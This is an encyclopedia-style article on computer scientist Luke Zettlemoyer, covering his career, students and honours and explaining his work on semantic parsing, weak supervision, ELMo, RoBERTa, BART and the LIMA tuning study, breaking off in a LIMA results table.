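# Luke Zettlemoyer: career and research from MIT to the University of Washington and Meta

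## Career, students and honours

Luke Zettlemoyer is a computer scientist who studies how computers learn the meaning of human language. He is a professor at the University of Washington and a senior research director at Meta. As a doctoral student, he helped devise an early algorithm that learned from examples how to turn English sentences into formal expressions a computer can reason with. He later co-authored ELMo and RoBERTa, two systems that helped turn the field towards training a model on a large amount of text and then adapting it to particular tasks, the method on which today's chatbots are based.

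Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to analyse and produce human language. A language model is trained to predict words or other pieces of text from their context. Pretraining means training a model on large amounts of unannotated text before adapting it to particular tasks. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle founded by Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. In remarks to the New York Times that UW CSE (2014) reposted, Allen said he wanted a system that could reason about knowledge, not just return what people had already written. FAIR, the research laboratory of Facebook (now Meta), began as Facebook AI Research and is now called Fundamental AI Research. Its founding director, Yann LeCun, joined the company in December 2013, according to Fortune (2025).

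### Education and posts

Zettlemoyer earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and applied mathematics from North Carolina State University in 2000. His research advisers there were James Lester and Robert St. Amant (Coates, 2010, *Alumnus Zettlemoyer Named Assistant Professor at University of Washington*). The dblp bibliography page *Luke Zettlemoyer* lists a 2000 article he wrote with St. Amant and two others on programming by example, in which software works out a general procedure from a user's demonstration of a task.

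He then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he earned a master's degree in 2003 and a doctorate in 2009 under Michael Collins. His doctoral thesis was titled *Learning to map sentences to logical form*; a logical form is a formal expression of a sentence's meaning, such as a database query. His graduate work also extended beyond language. A 2007 journal article with Hanna Pasula and Leslie Pack Kaelbling dealt with learning symbolic models of domains where an action's outcome depends partly on chance, and Coates lists decision making under uncertainty among his interests. He won an international research fellowship from the US National Science Foundation in 2009, and by February 2010 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Edinburgh.

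Zettlemoyer joined the University of Washington as an assistant professor in July 2010 and has been on its faculty since. In 2017 he also became a senior research manager at AI2, where he spent a year, according to the Allen School, the university's school of computer science. GeekWire reported that he led AllenNLP, AI2's natural language processing project. He moved to Facebook in March 2018. *Facebook escalates AI talent wars* (Boyle, 2018), dated 23 March, reported that he had left AI2 the week before and started at Facebook that week.

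Facebook described Zettlemoyer as an associate professor when it announced his hire in July 2018. He was a full professor by the time the Allen School reported his election to the 2021 class of fellows of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main international society for NLP research, so he was promoted within three or four years of joining the company.

The order of his titles at Meta is less clear. He is a research director at Meta AI in that same fellowship announcement. He is also a research director in ICLR's *Office Hours*, a programme entry from a 2024 machine learning conference, and in GIX's *Luke Zettlemoyer*, a university profile that must be later than November 2022 because it refers to ChatGPT. TWIML AI's *Luke Zettlemoyer*, an undated podcast biography, gives his title as research manager, but it mentions the ACL fellowship, so it cannot date from his first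 years at the company. His title is "Senior Research Director" in Schmidt Sciences' *Luke Zettlemoyer*, which accompanies a 2025 fellowship. He was most likely promoted from research director to senior research director in 2024 or 2025, and the podcast biography is probably out of date.

Zettlemoyer's latest recorded post is senior research director at Meta, as listed on his University of Washington homepage in September 2026. It is less clear whether the job is still within FAIR, which he joined in 2018, because Meta has since reorganised its AI teams. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg put FAIR and the company's other AI teams into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to an internal memo reported by Fortune (2025). By 19 August that division had four teams, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. FAIR, under Rob Fergus, kept the long-term research,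 while TBD Lab took over Meta's Llama language models. Zettlemoyer's homepage lists only "Meta", and his title would fit either kind of work.

### Students and postdocs

The homepage also lists 27 former students and postdocs (21 doctoral students, five postdocs and one master's student), most with a first job. The list omits Kenton Lee, who finished a doctorate in 2017 and whom the Allen School names among the students on the ELMo paper, and Mike Lewis, a former postdoc who became one of Zettlemoyer's most regular co-authors. It doesn't include later job changes, so each job below dates from the year beside it and may have changed since.

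Several of Zettlemoyer's earlier students tried to connect language to something outside the text. Yoav Artzi (doctorate 2015, then assistant professor at Cornell) worked with Zettlemoyer on a system that carried out instructions using both their wording and the surrounding situation. Cynthia Matuszek (2014, then the University of Maryland, Baltimore County), whom the roboticist Dieter Fox co-advised, worked on robots that could pick out unfamiliar objects from a description of their physical attributes. Mark Yatskar (2017, then the University of Pennsylvania) introduced "situation recognition" with Zettlemoyer and the computer vision researcher Ali Farhadi. In situation recognition, a program names the main activity in an image and the actors, objects and places involved. Srinivasan Iyer (2019, then Facebook) wrote a thesis on turning natural language into general-purpose source code. Artzi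 now runs a lab, from which Anne Wu graduated in 2026, with a fellowship at Harvard to follow.

Other students worked on what sentences mean and how to test whether a program has understood them. Luheng He and Nicholas FitzGerald (both 2018, then Google Research) wrote theses on shallow semantics, including semantic role labelling, which marks who did what to whom in a sentence. Julian Michael's thesis (2022, then a postdoc at New York University) concerned data-driven theories of language understanding. Eunsol Choi (2019, then the University of Texas at Austin) studied how programs learn about the people, places and things mentioned in a text. Choi and Mandar Joshi (2021, no first job listed) also helped build TriviaQA, a large reading-comprehension dataset from 2017. Its questions were full sentences that people had written without any particular NLP task in mind, which made it harder for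 a program to exploit the habits of annotators who write questions for a dataset.

From about 2019, the students' work was mostly on pretraining and large language models. Danqi Chen, a postdoc until 2019 and then an assistant professor at Princeton, co-authored SpanBERT with Joshi, a pretraining method in which the model predicts whole stretches of missing text. Sewon Min (2024, then the University of California, Berkeley) wrote a thesis on how language models use data. One of Min's papers from that period, co-authored with Suchin Gururangan and others, proposed keeping legally risky text out of a model's training data and in a separate store that the model can retrieve from. Gururangan's own thesis (2024, then Meta) was about decentralising large language models through the way developers handle their data, a theme close to the project for which Zettlemoyer won a fellowship a year later.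 Tim Dettmers (2024, then Carnegie Mellon) worked on making large models cheap enough for people without big budgets. QLoRA (2023), Dettmers's best-known paper with Zettlemoyer, greatly reduced the memory needed to adapt a model by storing its parameters in compressed form, at four bits each. Artidoro Pagnoni (2025, then Meta) was first author of the Byte Latent Transformer, a language model that works on raw bytes instead of the usual word fragments.

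According to the list, thirteen of the 27 became assistant professors. Nine went to Google or Meta. The four who joined Google left Zettlemoyer's group between 2016 and 2018, and the five who joined Facebook or Meta left between 2019 and 2025. Zettlemoyer himself joined Facebook in 2018. The pattern suggests that his second job opened a route for his students, but nine people is a small sample, and the list gives no reasons for their moves. The list is also not perfectly reliable on jobs. It gives Terra Blevins (2024) a first post at Northeastern University, whereas the ACL's table of officers for 2026 lists Blevins at the University of Vienna.

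### Collaborators

By 2025, dblp listed 240 conference and workshop papers and 14 journal articles by Zettlemoyer, nearly all of them with co-authors. A handful of co-authors appear repeatedly, and most of them have moved among the same few institutions. According to a Facebook AI biography, Mike Lewis earned his doctorate at Edinburgh, came to the University of Washington as a postdoc to work with Zettlemoyer, and then joined FAIR's Seattle office. The two were still publishing together in 2025. Wen-tau Yih is another frequent co-author, especially on models that look up documents before they answer.

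Zettlemoyer's closest collaborators at Washington also co-advised his students. Dan Weld co-advised Raphael Hoffmann and later Joshi, Yejin Choi co-advised Eunsol Choi, Noah Smith co-advised Gururangan, and Hannaneh Hajishirzi co-advised Min and Bhargavi Paranjape (2022, then Meta). After Zettlemoyer left AI2 for Facebook, the institute hired Smith and Yejin Choi, and in 2018 it hired Weld, who told GeekWire that he would divide his time between the institute and the university. Zettlemoyer continued to work with AI2 after leaving, and in 2024 he, Smith and Hajishirzi all helped write the papers on OLMo, the institute's language model, and Dolma, the collection of text used to train it. Yejin Choi has since left Seattle and holds posts at Stanford and at the chip company NVIDIA, according to Vector Institute's *Professor Yejin Choi*.

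In a university press item, Smith, a colleague and co-author of Zettlemoyer, called him "one of natural language processing's great pioneers" and credited him with foresight and the charisma to bring others along. Zettlemoyer's honours are a somewhat more independent measure of his standing.

### Honours and offices

Zettlemoyer has won best paper awards at three stages of his career. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence gave him one in 2005 for the parsing algorithm he devised with Collins. The ACL gave one in 2009 to a paper, written with MIT colleagues, on using reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train a program to carry out written instructions. The society's North American chapter, NAACL, gave one to the ELMo paper in 2018. By the Allen School's count, that paper had more than 9,200 citations when the school announced his ACL fellowship.

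Zettlemoyer received two honours in the first years of his professorship. The Allen Distinguished Investigator award (2014) is a research grant from Paul Allen's philanthropy, which supported his university work before he joined Allen's institute. The Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, or PECASE (2016), is the US government's highest honour for researchers starting independent careers; he received it under President Obama. He also received a smaller grant, the Amazon Research Award, in 2017. Amazon Science's *Luke Zettemoyer*, which misspells his name, describes the topic as recovering relationships of meaning that a text implies across sentences but does not state.

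Zettlemoyer was one of eight people named ACL fellows in 2021, and the third Washington faculty member to receive the title. The society reserves it for members who have made extraordinary contributions through research, service, or teaching and outreach. His citation lists "grounded semantics, semantic parsing, and representation learning", which covers both his early work on formal meaning and his later work on pretraining. In 2025 the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences awarded him an AI2050 Senior Fellowship to support future work on alternatives to the single large model that one developer trains on all available data.

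Zettlemoyer is not known to have won any prizes in 2026. His homepage listed none as of September that year, but this is weak evidence because the page also omitted his AI2050 fellowship.

He also served on the executive board of NAACL until the end of 2019. In 2024 the ACL's members elected him vice-president-elect, with a term from 1 January 2025, as the society's secretary announced in Zhao (2024), *ACL 2024 Election Results*. Some biographies shorten this to "elected ACL President", and his own homepage does so with the date 2024. ACL officers move up one step a year. In 2026 Zettlemoyer is vice president, under Barbara Plank of LMU Munich, and he is next in line to be president in 2027.

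## Semantic parsing at MIT and Edinburgh

Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a logical form, which a computer can execute or reason with. For the question "What states border Texas?", the logical form could be λx.state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas), which picks out every x such that x is a state and x borders Texas. The notation comes from the lambda calculus, a formal language for writing functions. Here λx marks x as the function's input, and ∧ means "and". A program can run the expression against a geography database to list those states.

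Syntactic parsing is a smaller task than semantic parsing. A syntactic parser can identify "Texas" as the object of "border", but its output isn't linked to any relation in a database. Other systems answer questions without producing a logical form. A search engine finds pages that share words with the question, and a chatbot writes its answer directly. A logical form takes more work to produce, but a person can check it and use it to answer questions that nobody has answered in writing, such as "What states border the state that borders the most states?"

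The drawback is that someone must first choose a subject and define its predicates, the basic properties and relations such as "state" and "borders". Mooney (2004), in *Learning Semantic Parsers*, thought this dependence on a single subject partly explained why researchers avoided the problem. Raymond Mooney's group at the University of Texas at Austin had worked on it since the early 1990s, and he knew of no other recent research on learning to map language into logical form. Zettlemoyer took up the problem at MIT with his adviser, Collins, and they published an algorithm in 2005.

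### From words to a logical form

Zettlemoyer and Collins used combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which the Edinburgh linguist Mark Steedman developed. In a CCG, each word carries a syntactic category and a piece of meaning, and a few rules combine both together. Zettlemoyer and Collins (2005), in *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*, illustrated this with the sentence "Utah borders Idaho". It needs three entries in the grammar's lexicon, or dictionary:

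| Word | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | `NP` | utah |
| borders | `(S\NP)/NP` | λx.λy.borders(y, x) |
| Idaho | `NP` | idaho |

NP stands for a noun phrase and S for a sentence. A forward slash marks something missing on the right, and a backslash marks something missing on the left. So "borders" becomes a sentence once it has a noun phrase on its right (the object) and another on its left (the subject). The derivation takes two steps:

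1. "borders" combines with "Idaho" on its right. The idaho constant replaces x, which gives "borders Idaho" the category `S\NP` and the meaning λy.borders(y, idaho). This is a sentence that still lacks a subject.
2. "borders Idaho" combines with "Utah" on its left. The utah constant replaces y, which gives the category `S` and the meaning borders(utah, idaho).

Questions use the same combining rules, but the entry for "what" is more complicated because it has to join the meaning of a noun ("states") to the meaning of a verb phrase ("border Texas") with an "and".

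### Learning the lexicon

Getting the lexicon is the hard part. Zettlemoyer and Collins trained their system on sentences paired with logical forms, but the pairs did not show which word contributes which part of the meaning, or in what order the words combine. They supplied entries for names in the database, such as the US states, and for a few words useful on any subject, such as "what", and the algorithm had to find the rest.

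The learning method starts by producing far more candidate entries than it needs. A procedure named GENLEX applies ten hand-written rules to the logical form to get a set of possible categories. One rule turns each constant, such as utah, into a noun phrase, and another turns each two-place relation, such as borders, into a transitive verb. GENLEX then pairs every category with every unbroken run of words in the sentence. "Utah borders Idaho" has six such runs, and the rules yield six categories, so GENLEX produces 36 candidate entries, of which the derivation needs only three. Many of the others are nonsense, such as an entry in which "borders" is a noun phrase meaning Idaho.

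To choose between derivations, the system gives every lexical entry a numerical weight. For a sentence S, the probability of reaching the logical form L by the derivation T is:

P(L, T | S; θ) = exp(f(L, T, S) · θ) / Σ exp(f(L′, T′, S) · θ)

Here f(L, T, S) lists how many times the derivation uses each lexical entry, and θ lists the entries' weights, so f · θ is the total weight of the entries used. The denominator of this log-linear model sums over every derivation that the grammar allows for S. If "New York" could mean either the city or the state, and the two resulting derivations had total weights of 2 and 1, the model would give them probabilities of about 73% and 27%. Several derivations can lead to the same logical form, so the parser adds up their probabilities and returns the logical form with the highest total.

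Training alternates between pruning the lexicon and adjusting the weights. To prune, the algorithm parses each training sentence with all of its candidate entries, finds the most probable derivation that gives the correct logical form, and keeps only the entries used in that derivation. It then re-estimates the weights. An entry's weight rises if the entry is more common in derivations that reach the correct logical form than in the sentence's derivations overall, and falls if it is less common. With new weights, the next round of pruning may keep different entries. Pruning can't make the parser less accurate on its training sentences, because it leaves the best correct derivation in place and removes only competing derivations.

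Zettlemoyer and Collins ran this cycle twice. On geography questions, pruning reduced the average number of entries per training sentence from 393.8 to 5.1. One of the highest-weighted remaining entries paired "the largest" with a meaning that selects whichever member of a set has the greatest area.

### The 2005 results

Zettlemoyer and Collins tested the parser on two sets of database questions that Mooney's group had collected. Geo880 has 880 questions about US geography, which they split into 600 for training and 280 for testing. Jobs640 has 640 questions about job listings, split into 500 and 140. They counted a logical form as correct only if it was entirely correct. Precision is the share of the parser's outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of all test sentences for which it gives a correct output. They compared the parser with COCKTAIL, from Tang and Mooney (2001), *Using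 Multiple Clause Constructors in Inductive Logic Programming for Semantic Parsing*.

| Measure | Zettlemoyer and Collins | COCKTAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Geo880 precision | 96.3% | 89.9% |
| Geo880 recall | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| Jobs640 precision | 97.4% | 93.3% |
| Jobs640 recall | 79.3% | 79.8% |

Precision is much higher than recall because the parser gave no output for many sentences. The Jobs640 scores, 97% precision and 79% recall, fit a count in which the parser produced logical forms for 114 of the 140 test sentences and got 111 of them right.

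The comparison with COCKTAIL is rougher than it looks in the table. Tang and Mooney used a larger set of 1,000 geography sentences, which they split into ten parts, testing on each part after training on the other nine. They also applied an easier standard, counting a query as correct if it returned the right answers, even if it differed from the reference query. COCKTAIL also started with an extensive lexicon that paired words with predicates, while the 2005 parser had to learn these pairings. These differences mostly favoured COCKTAIL, so the new parser's higher precision is probably real, but the small differences in recall mean little. Neither system's Jobs640 score is much evidence of how well it would handle ordinary users' questions, since Tang and Mooney report that a simple grammar generated 400 of the 640 questions.

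### Was it the first?

The Allen School credits Zettlemoyer and Collins with "the first algorithm for automatically mapping natural language sentences to logical form", but adds a long qualification about statistical learning, a log-linear model and CCG. The claim would be false without the qualification, because nine years earlier Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, trained a system named CHILL on sentences paired with database queries. Its learned parsers did better than an existing hand-built parser on questions about US geography.

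CHILL's parser, by contrast, read a sentence from left to right and kept a stack of partial meanings. In training, CHILL learned logical rules for when to add to the stack or combine what was on it. It assigned no probabilities, and at first a person had to supply the lexicon. Mooney's group later built WOLFIE, which learned the lexicon from the same training sentences.

Earlier systems had also used probabilities. In *Automated Construction of Database Interfaces* (2000), Tang and Mooney built a version that searched for the most probable parse, and they cited two statistical systems, from 1995 and 1996, for airline queries. Other researchers applied log-linear models to CCG in 2003, but only for syntax. Zettlemoyer and Collins knew of one earlier system, from 2004, that learned a CCG with meanings, but it needed training data with every derivation written out.

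Zettlemoyer and Collins's 2005 algorithm learned both the word meanings of a CCG and its log-linear weights from sentences and logical forms alone. They reported that the earlier approach with a learned lexicon had done worse than the original CHILL, which was well behind COCKTAIL. Their parser learned most of its lexicon and still roughly matched COCKTAIL's recall.

### Unknown words and loose phrasing

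The 2005 parser was accurate but brittle. If it had learned "borders" but not "adjoins", it could build no derivation for "Utah adjoins Idaho" and would return nothing. Unfamiliar word order caused the same kind of failure. In development tests, the learner couldn't parse 9.3% of its own geography training sentences. It failed on "Through which states does the Mississippi run", for example, because GENLEX produced no entry for "run" that could connect with "through" at the front of the sentence.

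*Online Learning of Relaxed CCG Grammars for Parsing to Logical Form* (Zettlemoyer and Collins, 2007) took on the harder problem of parsing casual speech, using ATIS, a collection of requests for flight information. One request reads "on may four atlanta to denver delta flight 257". It has no verb, it leaves out "from", and its parts could come in almost any order.

Zettlemoyer and Collins added relaxed rules to the grammar so that it could parse phrases with unusual word order or missing words. In "flights one way", for instance, the entry for "one way" requires a noun on its right, but the noun is on its left. One relaxed rule ignores the required direction, so the phrase gets the same meaning as "one-way flights". Another deals with missing words: in "flights Boston to New York", it converts "Boston" into a phrase meaning "from Boston". Because such loose rules also permit many bad parses,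 Zettlemoyer and Collins gave each rule its own weight, and training set the penalty for using it. They also let the system learn to penalise implausible logical forms, such as a flight with two cities of origin.

They added an optional second pass for unfamiliar words. If a sentence had no parse, the parser tried again and could skip words, with a penalty. This could help it parse a sentence with an unknown filler word, but it didn't supply the meaning of the skipped word. If the parser didn't know "adjoins", it still couldn't recover the relation in "Utah adjoins Idaho".

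The 2007 paper also replaced the training procedure. The new algorithm goes through the examples one at a time and generates candidate entries only when the current grammar gets a sentence wrong. On the geography data, four passes took less than four hours, compared with more than 12 for the old method.

Zettlemoyer and Collins developed the system on 4,978 flight requests and tested it on 448 others. On a single pass, it had a precision of 90.6% and a recall of 81.9% for entirely correct logical forms, giving an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 86.1%. Word-skipping raised recall to 84.6% but lowered precision to 85.8%, so F1 fell slightly. On a more lenient measure that credits each correct detail, such as the destination, the system with word-skipping reached an F1 of 95.9%. The best earlier result, by Yulan He and Steve Young, was 90.3%.

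On the development set, the full system had an F1 of 80.4% for entirely correct logical forms. F1 fell the most, to 53.0%, when Zettlemoyer and Collins kept the relaxed rules but removed the weights that penalized their use. It was 72.2% without the rules for flexible word order and 65.6% without those for missing words. The new method helped less on Geo880, where it raised single-pass recall from 79.3% to 83.2% but lowered precision from 96.3% to 95.5%.

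### Learning from reward

Both of these parsers needed a logical form for every training sentence. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (2009), Branavan, Chen, Zettlemoyer and Regina Barzilay tried to train without this annotation by translating instructions directly into actions on a computer. A program can carry out an action and check its effect.

Their system reads an instruction, chooses an action such as clicking a button, carries it out, and repeats until it reaches the end of the document. A log-linear model sets the probability of each action, as it does for derivations in the 2005 parser, but its features describe both the words and what is on the screen. At the end the system receives a reward, a number measuring how well the attempt went. Training then adjusts the model's weights, making the chosen actions more likely if the reward was positive and less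 likely if it was negative.

Branavan and colleagues tried this on 128 Microsoft help articles, which the system followed on a simulated Windows 2000 machine, and on 50 tutorials for the puzzle game Crossblock. The puzzle reward was simple, because a program can tell whether a puzzle is still solvable. Checking whether the system had fixed a Windows problem was too hard, so the researchers used a rough substitute. The reward was −1 if no word in the next instruction matched anything on the screen, because an earlier step had probably gone wrong. Otherwise the reward was positive, and higher if the system had used more of the words and taken fewer actions.

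| Training | Windows: correct actions | Windows: fully correct articles | Crossblock: fully correct tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 28.7% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Reward only | 64.7% | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| Reward plus some annotation | 72.3% | 47.5% | 52.3% |
| Full annotation | 75.6% | 52.5% | 63.0% |

The middle option used annotations for 20 of the 70 Windows training articles and 10 of the 40 training tutorials.

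According to the paper's abstract, the method "can rival" supervised learning, which trains on fully annotated examples. That is a fair claim for single actions in Windows, especially with a little annotation, but a more generous one for whole articles, where one mistake can spoil everything after it. Of 40 test articles, the system got 15 entirely right with reward alone, 19 with some annotation and 21 with full annotation.

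A version of the system that couldn't see the tutorial text still solved 34% of the puzzles, so a good part of the 45% came from learning the game. Learning from reward also still required some human work, because the researchers had to devise a suitable check for each task.

### Splitting sentences at Edinburgh

GENLEX, the remaining hand-built part of the CCG parsers, had rules that suited English and one style of logical form. Zettlemoyer worked with Tom Kwiatkowski, Sharon Goldwater and Steedman at Edinburgh on removing it. The fellowship he won in 2009 supported the work, though he had moved to Washington by the time the results appeared. *Inducing Probabilistic CCG Grammars from Logical Form with Higher-Order Unification* (Kwiatkowski, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2010) reversed the direction of the search. Its algorithm starts with the whole sentence as one entry and breaks it up, whereas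 GENLEX proposes small entries and tries to build the sentence from them.

"New York borders Vermont", for example, starts as a single item with the meaning next_to(ny, vt). The algorithm looks for two smaller meanings that recombine to give the original. One solution is λx.next_to(ny, x) for "New York borders" and vt for "Vermont". Finding such pairs is higher-order unification, the problem of filling in unknown functions so that two expressions become equal. No procedure can solve every case of this problem, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues limited the kinds of split.

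The system needs evidence from more than one sentence to learn whether "Vermont" means vt or λx.next_to(ny, x). It starts from statistics on which words and constants occur together, then adjusts its weights as it parses the training set. It can also rejoin the pieces of a split that leads to too many wrong parses.

This removed both the GENLEX rules and the hand-written entries for words such as "what" and "the". The researchers kept a list of proper names for a fair comparison with earlier systems, which had used such lists, but noted that the algorithm could run without it.

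The new system's main gain was generality. On the 280 Geo880 test questions, it had an F1 of 89.3%, compared with 88.8% for the 2007 parser and 87.0% for the 2005 one. On a smaller set of 250 questions in four languages, it scored 84.7% in English, 84.4% in Japanese, 83.6% in Spanish and 78.1% in Turkish. A rival system based on machine translation was slightly better in Spanish and Japanese, but it handled only one style of logical form, while the Edinburgh method handled two. The learned grammars also reflected differences in word order. In Japanese, the question marker "nan desu ka" comes at the end of a sentence, and its learned category takes its arguments from the left.

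The method did not model how words change form, so it had to learn four Turkish forms of "river" as four unrelated words. It also still needed a logical form for every training sentence, a limitation that Zettlemoyer later worked on with Yoav Artzi at Washington.

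## From annotated meanings to pretraining

The parsers described so far learned mostly from sentences already translated into logical form. Experts have to do this annotation, and each new subject requires more of it. Much of Zettlemoyer's work at the University of Washington used evidence that was easier to obtain, such as the results of carrying out instructions. Ordinary text with no annotation was another source, and it came to matter far more.

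### Learning from where a route ends

In *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013) trained a parser to follow directions around a simulated map of hallways, chairs and lamps. The program can turn left, turn right, move forward or do nothing. Given "move forward twice to the chair", it uses a combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) to build a logical form describing a forward move of length two that ends at the chair. It then looks for a sequence of actions that fits the description.

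The main training set contains no logical forms, so the algorithm learns through weak supervision, which means training on indirect evidence where full annotation is missing. Each example has an instruction, a starting position and a validation function, which returns 1 for a correct sequence of actions and 0 for any other. Artzi and Zettlemoyer tried two validation functions. One accepted only the exact route a person had taken, and the other accepted any route that ended in the same position. For each instruction, the algorithm tries possible word meanings and finds the highest-scoring interpretations that the validation function accepts. It adds the word meanings used in those interpretations to the lexicon, then adjusts its weights to favour those interpretations over ones that fail.

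This signal is ambiguous because many logical forms lead to the same square. The surroundings help narrow the options. People in this data used "chair" for chairs, sofas and barstools, but if only a sofa is nearby, only one of those readings can be carried out. When the researchers removed this link between parsing and acting, the share of instruction sequences completed in development tests fell from 59% to 32%.

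Artzi and Zettlemoyer's parser completed 31.9% of sequences on the standard version of the data, where each sequence has four or five sentences and one mistake can make the whole sequence fail. The best earlier system trained on the same data completed 20.2%. The parser still completed 30.9% when it had only the final position to learn from.

The weaker signal may have reduced the parser's accuracy on meaning more than on navigation. On 105 test sentences with hand-written logical forms, the parser got 51% exactly right after training on full routes and 44% after training on final positions, though the second figure varied a lot between runs. The method also needed some manual work at the start to produce 141 lexical entries from 12 instruction sequences. The journal that published the paper gave Artzi and Zettlemoyer its Test of Time award in 2025.

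A validation function is useful only where a program can act and something can check the result. Language models can train on any text, because the text itself supplies the next word to predict.

### ELMo

By 2018 most NLP systems began by turning each word into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar uses have similar lists. The usual methods gave each word a single vector, so "bank" had the same one in a sentence about loans as in a sentence about rivers. ELMo, which Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, built at AI2 and the University of Washington, computes a new vector each time a word occurs. It works in three steps:

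1. One language model reads a sentence from left to right and learns to predict the next word. Another reads from right to left and learns to predict the previous word. Both are LSTMs, neural networks that carry a memory along from word to word. The researchers trained them on about 30 million sentences.
2. Each model has two layers. At every word, ELMo joins the forward and backward states of each layer, which gives one vector for layer 1 and one for layer 2. Layer 0 is a vector computed from the word's spelling alone, so it is the same in every sentence.
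3. A separate system for some task, such as answering questions, learns how much of each layer to use.

For the word at position k, the result is a weighted sum:

ELMo(k) = γ · (s₀h₀(k) + s₁h₁(k) + s₂h₂(k))

Here h₀, h₁ and h₂ are the three layers' vectors. The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the whole vector. The task's own system learns these four numbers from its annotated examples, while the language models stay fixed.

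Take the sentences "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank was muddy". When the forward model reaches "bank" it has read the same two words in both, so its state is identical. Only the backward model has already passed "rates" or "muddy". In this made-up example with γ = 1, the first number in each pair comes from the forward model and the second from the backward model:

| Layer | Weight | "bank" with "rates" | "bank" with "muddy" |
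|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (spelling) | 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.9) | (0.4, −0.7) |
| 2 | 0.3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, −0.9) |
| Weighted sum | | (0.48, 0.79) | (0.48, −0.52) |

The two vectors now differ, so a question-answering system can treat the two banks differently. Peters and colleagues showed the same effect with "play". The nearest neighbours of its ordinary vector were words such as "game" and "football". With the language models' vectors, a sentence about a Broadway play was closest to another about actors, and one about a baseball play was closest to another about a ballplayer.

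The researchers then added ELMo to an existing system for each of six tasks. The scores are accuracy for textual entailment and sentiment, and F1 for the other four.

| Task | Without ELMo | With ELMo | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 81.1 | 85.8 | 24.9% |
| Textual entailment (does one sentence follow from another?) | 88.0 | 88.7 | 5.8% |
| Semantic role labelling | 81.4 | 84.6 | 17.2% |
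| Linking mentions of the same person or thing | 67.2 | 70.4 | 9.8% |
| Finding names | 90.2 | 92.2 | 21% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 51.4 | 54.7 | 6.8% |

All six results were the best so far for a single model, though the entailment result beat the previous best by only 0.1 points. Most of the benefit came from having context at all. In development tests on question answering, the top layer alone raised the score from 80.8 to 84.7, and the weighted sum of all the layers raised it to 85.2.

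ELMo also reduced the need for annotation. With ELMo, a semantic role labelling system trained on 1% of the examples did about as well as the same system trained on 10% without it.

### RoBERTa and BART

Google's BERT soon replaced the LSTMs with a transformer, a network that processes all the words of a passage together. BERT's training picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hides most of them, and has the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. Other groups published models with new training objectives and higher scores, but they often used more data too, so it was hard to tell what had caused the improvement. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture and varied how they trained it.

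Several of the changes made little difference on their own. Hiding different words on each pass through the data, instead of reusing a few fixed patterns, raised one question-answering score from 78.3 to 78.7 and lowered an entailment score from 84.3 to 84.0. BERT was also trained to judge whether two passages came from the same document, and dropping this task helped slightly. Processing more text per update, with the total computation held constant, had mixed effects.

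The large gains came when the researchers combined these changes and trained a bigger model for longer:

| Training of the large model | Text | Question answering (SQuAD 2.0) | Entailment (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 13 GB | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 16 GB | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| With more text | 160 GB | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| With five times as many steps | 160 GB | 89.4 | 90.2 |

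The biggest jump is between the first two rows, which used nearly the same text but different amounts of computation. The 100,000 steps used batches of about 8,000 sequences, or some 800 million in all, whereas BERT had trained on 256 million, many of them shorter. Much of the jump therefore probably came from more training, which fits Liu and colleagues' conclusion that BERT was "significantly undertrained". Using ten times as much text added only 0.4 and 0.3 points at first, and training longer then added more. RoBERTa averaged 88.5 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, against 88.4 for XLNet, a rival with a newer objective. The researchers acknowledged that XLNet and others might also improve with better tuning.

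BERT and RoBERTa fill in missing words well but are poorly suited to generating text. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to repair damaged text. They shuffled a document's sentences and replaced stretches of words with a single blank each. An encoder read the damaged version in both directions, and a decoder wrote out the original from left to right. BART equalled RoBERTa's F1 of 94.6 on an earlier version of the question-answering test. On a set of very short news summaries, it beat the previous best by about six points on ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

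All three systems are now mainly of historical interest. Transformers replaced ELMo's LSTMs, and large models that write from left to right replaced the designs of BERT and BART for general use. RoBERTa had 355 million parameters, and four years later Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta were working with a model of 65 billion.

### LIMA

A pretrained language model continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it on example requests and answers, then often apply reinforcement learning from people's ratings. In 2023 this could take millions of examples. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and 13 colleagues, including Zettlemoyer, tested how well a model would perform with only 1,000.

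According to their "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and learns from later tuning mainly which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning. They tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA without reinforcement learning, using 400 answers from the question site Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of fiction from Reddit, 200 answers they wrote themselves and 50 items from an existing collection of tasks.

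LIMA and five other models each answered 300 new prompts. Crowd workers compared two answers at a time and chose the better one, or neither.

| Rival model | Share of prompts where LIMA's answer was preferred or tied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% |

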